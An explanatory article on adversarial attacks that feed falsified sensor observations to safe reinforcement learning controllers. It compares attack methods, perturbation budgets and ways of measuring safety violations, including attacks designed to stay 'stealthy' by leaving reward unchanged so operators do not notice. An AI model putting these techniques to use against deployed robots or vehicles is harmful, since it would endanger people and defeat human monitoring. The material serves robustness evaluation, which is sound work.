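# How adversarial attacks make safe reinforcement learning agents break their constraints, and how attack strength is measured

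## What is a safe reinforcement learning agent, and what counts as an attack on it?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a simulated car. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a second number, the safety cost, which measures collisions, excess speed or whatever else the designer wants to prevent. The trained agent has to earn reward while keeping that cost under a set limit. An adversarial attack is deliberate interference that drives the cost up, most often through small errors added to the agent's sensor readings.

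Most such controllers are neural networks, and a small change in a neural network's input can greatly change its output. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, pointed out that earlier research had measured this weakness mainly by lost reward and had not formally studied its effect on safety. When they fed false observations to controllers that had incurred almost no safety cost in simulation, the controllers violated their constraints heavily.

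### The Car-Circle task

One of their test tasks, Car-Circle, contains all the parts of a safe RL problem. It is from Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022), a free collection of 16 simulated environments. A four-wheeled car drives on a flat plane, and at each time step its controller sets a target wheel speed and a target steering angle. The controller receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the car's position and motion. The rule that turns an observation into an action is the policy, written π. Here it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units that outputs a probability distribution over actions.

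The car earns reward by driving around a large circle. Apart from a small robot-specific term, the reward at each step is

reward = (x·v_y − y·v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|)

where x and y give the car's position relative to the centre, v_x and v_y its velocity, and r the radius of the circle. The numerator grows as the car travels faster around the centre, and the denominator grows as the car strays from the circle in either direction. The cost rule is simpler: 1 for every step that leaves the car outside a strip around the centre line, 0 otherwise. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, place the edges of the strip at x = 6 and x = −6.

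The strip is narrower than the circle, so earning the most reward conflicts with staying safe. If the circle had a radius of 10, a car moving around it at unit speed would earn 10 per step, while the same car at the point x = 6, y = 0 would earn only 1.2. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark with a very similar task, the best safe path follows two straight segments instead of the circle.

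An episode is one run of the task from a starting position to its last step. Liu and colleagues set the length of a Car-Circle episode to 300 steps. Each step outside the strip adds 1 to the episode's cumulative cost, so the total is the number of steps the car spent outside.

Learning algorithms usually discount future rewards and costs when adding them up, multiplying an amount t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, the value in these experiments, a violation 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.61 of an immediate one. A critic is a learned function that predicts such a sum. The cost critic, Q_c(s, a), estimates the discounted cost if the car takes action a in state s and then continues under its policy, and the reward critic, Q_r(s, a), does the same for reward. Training adjusts each critic to bring its prediction for the current step closer to the cost or reward just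 received plus γ times its prediction for the next step. An accurate cost critic ranks the available actions by danger, which makes it useful to both attackers and designers.

### The constraint and how training enforces it

The standard model of safe RL is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a cost function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. The designer then chooses a cost limit κ, and the problem becomes:

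maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

R(π) and C(π) are the expected cumulative reward and the expected cumulative cost under policy π.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may leave an agent that learns nothing. The constraint does reduce reward, however. On Car-Circle, Gronauer trained one controller with an algorithm that ignores cost and found an average cost of 5.49 times the limit. A constrained version of the same algorithm lowered the cost to 0.89 times the limit and kept 76% of the reward.

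PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm behind most of the controllers that Liu and colleagues attacked, adjusts the penalty during training. It combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that improves a policy in deliberately small steps, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a variable weight on the cost. The quantity to maximise is

R(π) − λ · (C(π) − κ)

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. PPO improves the policy on the combined score while λ is held fixed. The algorithm then raises λ if the measured cost exceeds the limit κ, so that violations weigh more heavily in the next round, and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit. Gronauer observed that Lagrangian methods can swing around the limit. Liu and colleagues used a variant that damps these swings with a PID controller, a standard industrial feedback rule that responds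 to the current excess, the accumulated past excess and the rate of change.

This procedure constrains only the average cost across episodes. With a limit of 5, a policy that incurs no cost in nineteen episodes and a cost of 100 in the twentieth satisfies the constraint exactly. The Car-Circle controllers of Liu and colleagues had a mean cost of 1.32 against a limit of 5, with a standard deviation of 3.61, so their violations must have clustered in a minority of episodes. Fan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot that was allowed to exceed a speed limit in up to 5% of steps. Without any attack, it did so in 4.2% of steps and therefore complied. Ray and colleagues mention stricter formulations, such as limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average of the worst outcomes, or on each state separately, but the constraint on the mean remains the usual one.

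The average is also measured under the starting positions, physics and accurate sensors of the training environment. Gronauer shuffles the layout between episodes so that policies do not memorise a single course, which widens the range of conditions but keeps the observations accurate. Fairly mild departures from these conditions can be enough to invalidate the result. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of at most 0.05 to each number in the observation, with no adversary choosing it, the mean cost on Car-Circle rose from 1.32 to 29.56, almost six times the limit. Fan and colleagues later measured 39.1 on one of the controllers released by Liu's group, with noise twice as large.

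### One attacked control step

An attacker replaces the random noise with errors chosen for their effect. The policy under attack is called the victim. The tester freezes it, so it learns nothing from the attack. Fan and colleagues treat the complete deployed controller as the victim, including any filter that corrects the network's output before it reaches the motors. The following step uses invented numbers for the car near the edge of its strip.

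1. *True state.* The car is at x = 5.95, heading slightly outwards. The edge lies at 6.
2. *False observation.* The sensor reads 5.95. The attacker subtracts 0.10, and the policy receives 5.85.
3. *Chosen action.* The policy selects a steering angle that would suit a car at 5.85. The turn is too gentle.
4. *True next state.* The simulator applies this angle to the real car, which ends the step at x = 6.01 and incurs a cost of 1.

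The true state s produces an observation o, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the policy draws its action a from π(· | o + δ). The next state follows from P(· | s, a), which depends on the true state, so the false observation changes the car's path only by changing the action. The environment computes both reward and cost from what really happened. At the next step, the attacker reads the new, true observation and computes a new perturbation.

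The attacker can change what the victim observes but cannot choose its actions directly. A perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of each change, so the attacker can only obtain actions that the victim would choose for some nearby observation. If the victim responds to every observation within the budget with a safe action, no perturbation within that budget can make it break its constraints.

The false reading can come from ordinary error as well as from sabotage. Liu and colleagues use the adversary to model sensor noise and errors in the perception software that processes raw measurements, with the worst possible error representing one that could occur by chance. Fan and colleagues consider a deliberate intruder. Their robot compresses its camera image into 128 numbers and adds its measured speed and rate of turn, and the attack altered these 130 numbers before they reached the policy.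 This assumes that the intruder has compromised the perception system; the researchers did not try to deceive the camera itself.

### Other points of attack

Observations are only one place where an adversary can enter. The main alternatives are:

- **Actions and physical forces.** The adversary alters the command after the policy has issued it, pushes the vehicle, or changes the friction of the ground.
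- **Other agents.** A second driver, or a compromised member of a team of robots, behaves so as to lead the victim into a violation.
- **Training.** The adversary corrupts the rewards, costs or recorded data from which the policy learns, so that the finished policy already contains the fault.

A violation means something different for each kind of attack. A strong enough push will carry any car out of its strip, however good the controller, so the result of such a test depends as much on the strength of the push as on the policy. A false observation does not change what the car can physically do. If a safe action existed for the true state, the victim could still have taken it, and the failure lies in how the policy responds to its input. With a training attack, the first violation may happen long after the adversary has gone.

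### Why lost reward is not lost safety

Much of the older work on attacking reinforcement learning aims to reduce the victim's reward. This is often the wrong goal for an attack on a safe RL agent, because the agent can lose reward without breaking its constraints. A car that arrives late loses reward, but its safety cost is zero if it hits nothing and stays within its speed limit.

Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack that seeks the lowest possible reward. On Car-Run, where a car should drive fast along a corridor, the reward fell from about 561 to 497 and the cost stayed at zero. On the same task with a four-legged robot, the attack removed about 180 points of reward and left a mean cost of 0.03. The cost rule explains much of this. These tasks penalise speed above a threshold, which is one of the two ways to break the rules, and an attack that slows the robot down makes it less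 likely to exceed that threshold.

Attacks that disrupt behaviour without targeting safety have less predictable effects. The Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attack changes the victim's actions as much as possible, regardless of safety. On Car-Circle, it cut the reward from 447 to 181, but the mean cost stayed just under the limit of 5, at 4.91. Against a drone on the Run task, it raised the mean cost from zero to 48.3. Such an attack may therefore still cause violations, but only where the disrupted behaviour happens to be dangerous.

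An attack can also raise the safety cost while barely lowering the reward. In a driving simulation, Fan and colleagues raised the mean number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the victim's reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. An operator who watched only the reward would have noticed little. An attack on a safe RL agent therefore has to be judged by the safety cost it produces, and the reward mainly shows whether the attack would attract attention.

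### The benchmark tasks and their cost rules

Much of this research uses the same small group of simulated tasks, each with its own definition of a violation. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies the Circle and Run tasks for several robots, including a car, a four-rotor drone and the four-legged Ant. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving quickly between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. Fan and colleagues place the boundaries 2 units from the centre line, set the speed limit at 1.5, and count at most one violation per step, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula assigns a cost of 2 when a robot breaks both rules at once. *LOCU* (2026), which deals with training under several constraints at once, still uses the Circle task, but supplements the original boundary cost with costs for driving too fast and too slowly.

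OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has 18 main environments, whose layouts change at random each episode. Events such as running into clutter add to the cost, according to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*. The later Safety-Gymnasium includes Velocity tasks, in which a step has a cost of 1 when the robot's speed exceeds a threshold.

In the driving simulator MetaDrive, Fan and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step in which the car exceeds 10 km/h. Collisions and departures from the road end the episode but add no cost, so a car that crashes early can finish with a low total cost.

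Cost limits also vary, even for the same task. For Car-Circle, Gronauer's default limit is a cost of 25 in an episode of up to 500 steps, or 5% of the steps, whereas Liu and colleagues allow 5 in 300, or 1.7%. An agent with a cumulative cost of 20 would meet Gronauer's limit but incur four times the cost that Liu and colleagues allow.

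## How are the attacker's budget and the damage measured?

Researchers set different cost limits, allow the attacker different amounts of interference, and measure the harm in different ways. They also sometimes use the same term for different things. An attack can be "effective" by one study's definition and still leave the victim within its cost limit, and two "black-box" attackers may know quite different things about their target.

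### The cap on each observation

Most tests cap the perturbation δ by its norm, a single number that expresses the size of a whole list of changes. Liu and colleagues define the permitted set as an ℓp-ball: all false observations whose distance from the true one, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. The two usual norms are

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε regardless of the others, so the permitted observations fill a box around the true one. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. With two coordinates and ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift both by 0.1. The ℓ2 length of that change is about 0.14, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

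The gap between an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget of the same size grows with the number of coordinates. The policy of Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot takes 130 numbers as input. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 can shift each of them by 0.1, which produces an ℓ2 change of 0.1 × √130 ≈ 1.14, more than eleven times ε. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the same numbers, would allow a shift of only about 0.009 in each. A budget of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the number of coordinates.

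Both of these studies used ℓ∞ in their experiments. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) also used it in attacks on controllers trained from formal safety specifications, as did *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) in attacks on teams of cooperating agents.

The cap applies separately at each control step. Fan and colleagues' search clips each coordinate to the range from o − ε to o + ε, then starts again from the next true observation. There is no separate limit on the total perturbation over an episode or on the change between steps, so a position reading may be 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next. A badly calibrated sensor that always reads 0.1 too high stays within the same budget, but its error doesn't vary from step to step as an attacker's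 can.

### Why ε cannot be compared across tasks

The number ε is in the units of the observation. If a controller receives its position in metres, ε = 0.1 allows an error of ten centimetres, but if it receives its position in kilometres, the same ε allows a hundred metres. A single ε also applies to different kinds of quantities in one observation, so 0.1 might mean ten centimetres of position, 0.1 metres per second of speed and 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, of heading.

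Fan and colleagues apply the cap to these raw coordinates, before the victim rescales its inputs, and choose a separate range for each environment. On three of their four Bullet tasks, ε is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. On the fourth, Drone-Circle, the main comparison uses 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. On MetaDrive, the budgets are 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007. The largest Bullet budget is about 29 times the largest MetaDrive budget, but this does not mean that the MetaDrive controller is 29 times as fragile, or even that it received a weaker attack.

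On the physical robot, ε is even harder to interpret. The 128 numbers that encode the camera image have no physical unit, so nobody can tell from ε = 0.1 alone how much the scene would have to change to shift them by the same amount. The speed reading is easier to judge. If it is in metres per second, a shift of 0.1 is 28% of the robot's 0.36 m/s speed limit, which is a large error.

The choice of ε often has little to do with real sensors. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 for their cars and 0.025 for their drones and four-legged robots, explaining that the car tasks are simpler and easier to train. A budget expressed as a multiple of each sensor's rated error would transfer better between machines, and engineers could use it to judge whether ordinary faults could cause errors that large.

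### Limits on steps, agents, search and knowledge

Two attacks with the same ε can still differ greatly in other ways, including how many steps they attack. The MAD attack perturbs every observation. Liu and colleagues built an adaptive version, AMAD, which perturbs an observation only when a cost critic places the state among the riskiest tenth of a batch. On Car-Circle, AMAD was the stronger attack even though it intervened less often. It raised the mean cost from 1.32 to 21.85, while MAD was less effective than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that MAD's disruption may keep the robot away from risky states.

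With a team of agents, the tester must also set how many of them the attacker controls. Zhu and colleagues call this number the compromised-agent budget, m. They pick the m agents at random and apply ε to each one's observation separately. On a simulated manipulation task with six agents, they held ε at 0.06 and attacked a team that incurred no cost without an attack. One of their attacks produced a mean team cost of 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three.

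The number of search steps also limits an attack, so a weak result can mean that the search stopped too soon. Most of the attacks here look for a perturbation by projected gradient search, which takes repeated small steps and returns to the permitted box whenever a step leaves it. Fan and colleagues allow their attack 25 steps of 0.05ε each, so it can move at most 1.25ε per coordinate. That is enough to get from the centre of the box to any face, but not from one face to the opposite one, which would take 40 steps. They gave one comparison attack 100 steps and ran the attacks released by Liu and colleagues with 60, whereas Liu and colleagues list 200 for their two strongest.

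The number of search iterations may matter only modestly in practice. When Zhu and colleagues increased the iteration counts of the three searches in their attack from 1, 5 and 5 to 10, 15 and 15, the mean cost on one victim rose from 18.3 to 20.9, with a standard deviation of about 10. Computing time can be a tighter limit outside a simulator, because a vehicle keeps moving while the attacker computes. Liu and colleagues report that their search finishes within 10 milliseconds, while the attacks on teams took roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step.

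The attacker's knowledge is the hardest budget to express as a number. Jiang and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows both the victim's policy and the system's transition function, grey-box if it knows one of them, and black-box if it knows neither. In all three settings, the attacker also knows the formal safety specification and can read and alter every sensor. Fan and colleagues' black-box attacker has no safety specification, but it has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment in which to train its own models. It makes no queries, meaning that it never evaluates the victim's policy outside the policy's normal operation.

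The attacker's knowledge of the agent can affect the damage more than the choice of attack does. On a task also called Car-Circle, with ε = 0.15, the white-box attack of Jiang and colleagues caused violations in 90.4% of episodes and the black-box version in 19.2%. They also ran three older attacks for comparison, but only with black-box access, so the best of those, at 16.8%, should be compared with the 19.2%. On PointGoal, where a robot must reach a target without entering hazards, the equal-access margin was wider, at 38.6% against 11.4%.

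### Random noise as the control

An attacker chooses a harmful direction for the error, but the measured damage also includes any harm that an error of that size would do regardless of direction. Only a comparison with random noise of the same size can separate the two effects. Noise alone can do substantial harm. With ε = 0.10, Fan and colleagues found that uniform noise raised the mean cost from 0.1 to 34.0 on Car-Run and from zero to 128.8 on Drone-Run.

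Without a comparison to random noise, some failed attacks would look successful. The paper's attack raised the mean cost on Drone-Run from zero to 65.6, but uniform noise with the same budget produced about twice that cost in a separate 20-episode test. The attack beat random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of environment and budget, and Drone-Run at this budget was one of the three exceptions.

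Random noise came even closer to matching a directed attack in one of the multi-agent results. Zhu and colleagues attacked a team trained with MACPO, a safe multi-agent algorithm, whose clean cost was 66.1. With three compromised agents, their attack raised the cost to 129.8 and random noise raised it to 128.8, so almost all of the added cost came from the size of the perturbation. The attack left reward slightly above the clean level, while noise lowered it. On a team trained with another algorithm, MAPPO-Lag, noise caused no cost and the same attack caused a cost of 21.4, so the damage there depended on the perturbation's direction. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with other directed attacks rather than with noise, so it is unknown how much of the damage to their victims came from the perturbation's size and how much from its direction.

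Random noise with the same ε as an attack can still have a smaller ℓ2 length, because uniform noise between −ε and ε seldom reaches the edge of the box. Over 130 coordinates with ε = 0.1, its ℓ2 length is typically about 0.66, compared with 1.14 for a perturbation that uses the full allowance in every coordinate, as gradient attacks often nearly do. In their simulations, Fan and colleagues therefore also tested noise that set each coordinate randomly to −ε or +ε. On the robot, with ε = 0.2, they matched the noise to the attack in both its largest change and its ℓ2 energy. The noise drove the robot off the track in none of nine segments, whereas a directed attack using the victim's own gradients did so in all nine.

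### A rise in cost and a breach of the limit

Liu and colleagues define the effectiveness of an attack as the rise in expected cumulative cost:

J_E = C(π under attack) − C(π)

An attack counts as effective if J_E is above zero. The definition treats C as a discounted sum, but published results normally give undiscounted totals. With γ = 0.995, an episode with a violation at each of its 300 steps has a total cost of 300 but a discounted cost of about 156.

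A victim can still satisfy its constraint when J_E is positive. On Car-Run, AMAD raised the mean cost 23-fold, from 0.16 to 3.7, for a J_E of 3.54, but the victim stayed under the limit of 5. On Ant-Circle, the same circling task with a four-legged robot, AMAD raised the mean cost from 4.47 to 5.26. That J_E of 0.79 is small enough for sampling error to explain, but the measured mean crossed the limit.

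Cost rose more on Car-Run than on Ant-Circle, but only Ant-Circle exceeded its limit. J_E measures the cost that the attack added. The attacked cost divided by the limit κ shows whether the agent still meets the safety requirement, and this ratio is 0.74 on Car-Run and 1.05 on Ant-Circle. A controller trained to stay well below its limit can remain within it despite a large J_E, while a small increase can push one that operates close to the limit over it.

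### Violations per episode and per step

Cumulative cost counts every violating step, so it depends on episode length. Liu and colleagues ran Drone-Run for 100 steps, Car-Run for 200 and the circle tasks for 300. Each step can add at most one violation, so these lengths are also the maximum costs, and some of their strongest attacks came close to them. A cost of 79 means violations in most steps of a Drone-Run episode but only about a quarter of the steps on Car-Circle.

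The episode violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Jiang and colleagues measured it over 500 runs from random starting points and stopped each run when the system reached its goal or first broke a constraint. The measure suits hazards such as collisions, where a single event is unacceptable. It cannot distinguish a brief violation from a long one, because the run ends at the first violation.

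This rate also depends on the number of steps allowed. If a system has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, independent of earlier steps, about 5% of 50-step episodes would contain a violation, compared with more than 99% of 5,000-step episodes. Jiang and colleagues allowed 50 steps for an electric motor and a bicycle model, 5,000 for Car-Circle and 10,000 for PointGoal, so their percentages can't be used to rank these systems by fragility.

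They also give the reach rate, the share of runs that arrive at the goal. Under the white-box attack with ε = 0.15, 74.6% of PointGoal runs ended in a violation and 19.6% at the goal, so the other 5.8% ran out of time. Reporting both rates also makes errors visible. For one grey-box attack on PointGoal, the published figures are 30.6% violations and 80.8% arrivals. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible under the stopping rule, so at least one of them must be wrong.

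The per-step violation rate corrects for episode length. Fan and colleagues divide the total number of violating steps in all episodes by the total number of steps executed, rather than averaging the episodes' rates. If one episode has 10 violations in 10 steps and another has none in 290, the per-step violation rate is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, whereas the average of the two episodes' rates is 50%. The calculation assumes that a step counts at most once, however many rules it breaks.

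### When an attack ends the episode early

Many environments end an episode early when the robot crashes, falls or leaves the permitted area. The termination rate is the share of episodes that end this way. A strong attack can raise this rate, and each early ending removes steps in which further violations could have occurred.

Suppose attack A causes 60 violations in each 300-step episode, and attack B causes 25 violations in 50 steps before the environment ends the episode.

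| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cumulative cost | 60 | 25 |
| Episode violation rate | 100% | 100% |
| Per-step violation rate | 20% | 50% |
| Termination rate | 0% | 100% |
| Violating and undriven steps, as a share of 300 | 20% | 92% |

Attack A has more than twice the cumulative cost of attack B, but B has more than twice the per-step violation rate of A. Their episode violation rates are the same. Which attack did more harm depends on what B's early ending represents. B is clearly worse if the vehicle crashed, but its low total may be a fair description of the harm if an emergency brake stopped the vehicle safely.

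This reversal occurred in Fan and colleagues' experiments on Drone-Circle. As they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.20, the per-step violation rate under their attack rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the termination rate rose from 4% to 94%. The mean cumulative cost rose from 27.18 at ε = 0.01 to 54.82 at ε = 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at ε = 0.10. Episodes that end early have fewer steps in which to accumulate cost, so the totals alone could wrongly suggest that the drone coped better with larger errors. At a violation rate of 0.264, a full episode of 300 steps would have accumulated a cost of about 79.

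Their main graph for this task covers only budgets up to ε = 0.05, where total cost still rises, and the text gives the termination figures for larger budgets. Early termination may also explain an odd result from Liu and colleagues on Drone-Circle. Their Maximum Cost (MC) attack, which seeks the action with the highest predicted safety cost, produced a mean cost of 24.14, less than the 29.04 of the simpler AMAD attack. It also cut the reward from 707 to 153, which would fit episodes that ended early.

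One remedy is to count the steps that the victim never drove as violations. Fan and colleagues did this with their physical robot, on track segments of 300 steps. They calculated the cost by adding the violating steps to the steps left undriven after an exit, then dividing by 300. Under their attack without access to the victim, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments, the median segment lasted 93 steps, and the mean cost was 65.2%. In a segment that ends at step 93, the 207 undriven steps alone contribute 69%. The mean cost therefore reflects how early the robot left the track much more than how often it drove too fast.

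Training limited only the robot's speed, but the same score also includes a limit on its rate of turn. The researchers set this limit at the level that the clean policy exceeded 5% of the time. Adding it raised the clean cost from 4.2% to 9.0%. The turn limit helps detect erratic steering, but only the speed term should be compared with the 5% training limit.

### The signed margin of a formal specification

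Counts of violations ignore how far the system strayed. A car one centimetre outside its strip and a car five metres outside both incur a cost of 1. Jiang and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its operators include G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". A robot that must reach a goal and avoid hazards has the specification

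Φ = F(goal reached) ∧ G(hazards avoided)

Every such formula has a robustness value ρ, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it. The value is a margin, built up from simple inequalities:

- For a requirement f(s) < d, ρ is d − f(s).
- For "A and B", ρ is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger.
- For "always A", ρ is the smallest value reached during the period, and for "eventually A" the largest.
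- For "not A", the sign changes.

In the Car-Circle strip with edges at 6 and −6, the safety requirement is G(|x| < 6), and the robustness ρ is the smallest value of 6 − |x| during the episode. If the car gets as far as 5.8, its robustness is +0.2, and if it reaches 6.3, its robustness is −0.3. A small positive value means that the attack brought the car close to the edge without pushing it over.

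Robustness depends only on the worst moment of a run, so it ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that touches 6.3 for one step and a car that stays there for 200 steps both have a robustness of −0.3, while their cumulative costs are 1 and 200. Jiang and colleagues also report the average distance to the unsafe region, which adds some information about the rest of the run. This average does not replace a count of unsafe steps, because it can be low when a car stays close to the boundary for a long time without crossing it.

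The margin also mixes units. In one test, a moving cart had to stay within 0.4 metres of the centre for five seconds and keep a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. The value for these two limits is the smaller of 0.4 − |x| and 0.2 − |θ|, which compares metres with radians. The full specification also required the pole to come within 0.05 radians of upright during the first two seconds and stay there for a second. A controller could miss this last target without doing anything unsafe, so the published result, the share of runs that satisfy the whole specification, does not reflect safety alone.

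Jiang and colleagues count an attack as effective if the robustness of the safety requirement falls below zero. This is stricter than looking for a rise in cost, because the system must actually violate the requirement, but it doesn't account for how often the system did so before the attack. Their written definition also applies the formula to the perturbed observations, although the attack aims to make the true next state unsafe. With ε = 0.1, a car at 5.95 could appear to be at 6.05, and the formula would record a violation that never happened. Harm must be calculated from the true states, as Fan and colleagues do.

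### Whether the attack lowers the reward

Reward stealthiness is the change in expected reward under attack. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if this change is zero or positive. They reason that operators can easily monitor progress, speed or arrival times, whereas a safety signal may appear only when a collision happens. An operator would take a fall in reward as a warning but would probably mistake a rise for good performance.

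The test is deliberately one-sided, with no upper limit on reward. On Car-Run, the MC attack raised the reward from 561 to 625, an 11% increase. The attack passes the test, although it would have triggered an alarm set for any deviation above 10%. Liu and colleagues considered a two-sided definition and judged it stricter, but argued that engineers rarely set an upper bound on how well a system may perform.

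A threshold of exactly zero is also sensitive to chance. AMAD lowered the mean reward on Car-Run by 1.4, less than the standard deviation between episodes, but it did not count as stealthy under the strict rule. Zhu and colleagues include a tolerance, η_R, the largest fall in reward that a monitor would accept, but set it to zero in their experiments. The MetaDrive attack of Fan and colleagues lowered the reward by 9.8 out of 256.5, so it would count as stealthy with a tolerance of 10 but not with a tolerance of zero.

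Jiang and colleagues assume a different monitor, one that relies on the same compromised sensors as the robot. They require the attack to raise the robustness of the goal requirement, calculated from the falsified observations, so this monitor would show the robot making good progress wherever it really was. Liu and colleagues calculate reward from what the robot really did, so an attack could meet either condition without meeting the other.

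### Figures needed to compare two attacks

The three results below all carry the name Car-Circle and all use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| | Liu and colleagues, MC attack | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Victim's policy and cost critic | 20 recorded episodes and a matching environment | Victim's policy, transition function and safety specification |
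| Victim | PPO-Lagrangian, five training runs | One controller released by Liu's group | PPO policy trained on a formal specification |
| Longest episode | 300 steps | 300 steps | 5,000 steps, stopped at the first violation |
| Test episodes | 250 | 50 | 500 |
| Without attack | Mean cost 1.32 | Mean cost 1.14 | Violations in under 2% of episodes |
| Under attack | Mean cost 38.56 | Mean cost 80.60 | Violations in 48.8% of episodes |

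The results of Liu and of Fan and colleagues share a task, a budget and a unit of damage, so they can be compared cautiously, though one is an average over five controllers and the other comes from a single controller. The 48.8% figure cannot be compared with them. It comes from a different simulator, in which the car must avoid walls, and it cannot be converted to a mean cost because each run stopped at its first violation.

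A usable comparison of attacks on a trained policy needs the following figures. For attacks planted during training, it also needs others, such as how reliably a trigger causes the violation.

- The norm, ε, and the number and units of the coordinates that the attacker may change.
- The share of steps and the number of agents attacked.
- The search iterations per step, the number of queries, and a list of everything the attacker knows about the victim and its environment.
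- The cost without an attack and the cost under random noise of matched size.
- The mean cumulative cost under attack, beside the cost limit.
- The per-step violation rate, the episode violation rate, the termination rate and the longest permitted episode.
- The reward with and without the attack.
- The number of test episodes and of separately trained victims.

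## Why can a small error push a constrained agent over its limit?

A false observation can only make the victim take an action that it would take in some nearby state. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2023) give two reasons why this can be enough to break a constraint. First, the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit has no room left below that limit. Second, an attack can do more damage when the policy's actions change more sharply with its observations. However, their proof of the first point applies to an ideal policy that most of their trained agents did not match, and their formulas for the second often give numbers too large to be useful.

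### Tempting policies

A policy is feasible if its expected cumulative cost is no higher than the limit κ. The optimal policy is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if its expected reward is higher than the optimal policy's.

Their Lemma 1 states that every tempting policy violates the constraint. A tempting policy that stayed within the limit would be feasible and earn more than the best feasible policy, which is a contradiction.

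A safe RL problem is tempting if at least one policy that breaks the constraint earns more reward than the best safe policy. Car-Circle is an example, because a car that follows the whole circle earns more than one that stays inside the strip. Without tempting policies, the constraint would not reduce the reward the agent could earn, and ordinary reinforcement learning could in principle solve the task.

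Whether a problem is tempting depends on κ, the limit on the discounted sum of costs over many steps. The absence of tempting policies is guaranteed only if κ is at least the largest possible value of that sum, which is 200 for a cost of 1 per step and the discount factor of 0.995 used by Liu and colleagues. They say that κ only has to exceed the largest possible cost of a single step, but this condition is too weak. Car-Circle is tempting even though its largest cost per step is 1 and their κ is 5.

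Researchers who study learning from recorded data now also use the word in a related sense. *FAWAC* (2024) applies it to datasets of mostly high-reward trajectories that violate the constraint.

### An example: driving fast or slowly

Suppose an episode has a single decision. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 1, while driving slowly earns 6 and incurs no cost. The cost limit is 0.25. A policy that drives fast with probability q has an expected reward of 6 + 4q and an expected cost of q.

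| Probability of driving fast | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 0.25? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 20% | 6.8 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 25% (optimal) | 7.0 | 0.25 | Yes, exactly at it |
| 60% | 8.4 | 0.60 | No |

Suppose that false observations make the optimal policy drive fast 60% of the time. Its reward rises from 7 to 8.4, and its cost rises to 0.6, more than twice the limit. Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues generalises this result. If an attack raises the expected reward of an optimal policy, the attacked policy is tempting, so by Lemma 1 it must violate the constraint. Their Maximum Reward (MR) attack is based on this reasoning and seeks the action with the highest predicted reward. Liu and colleagues describe it as counter-intuitive that the attacker, like ordinary training, aims to increase reward.

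The proposition holds only if the victim is optimal. If an attack moves a cautious policy from 10% fast driving to 20%, the reward rises from 6.4 to 6.8 and the cost from 0.10 to 0.20. By the definitions of Liu and colleagues, this attack is both effective and stealthy, even though the cost stays within the limit.

Raising the reward of a poor policy can even make it safer. Suppose the car has a third option, weaving between lanes, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 0.5. An attack that replaced some of the weaving with slow driving would raise the reward and lower the cost.

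If the victim isn't optimal, a violation is certain only if its reward under attack exceeds the optimal policy's reward. In the example, an attacker would have to raise the cautious policy's reward above 7, not just above its original 6.4, to guarantee a violation. On a task like Car-Circle, nobody knows the optimal reward exactly, so neither an attacker nor a tester can easily check this condition.

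The proposition also assumes that the perturbation budget is large enough for the attack to raise the reward, so it cannot show that a small error is sufficient. For example, false observations of any size would have no effect on a policy that ignored its observations and drove fast at random 25% of the time. The proposition does not explain every successful MR attack either. On Car-Circle, the attack lowered the victim's reward and still caused many violations.

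### Why the optimal policy has no slack

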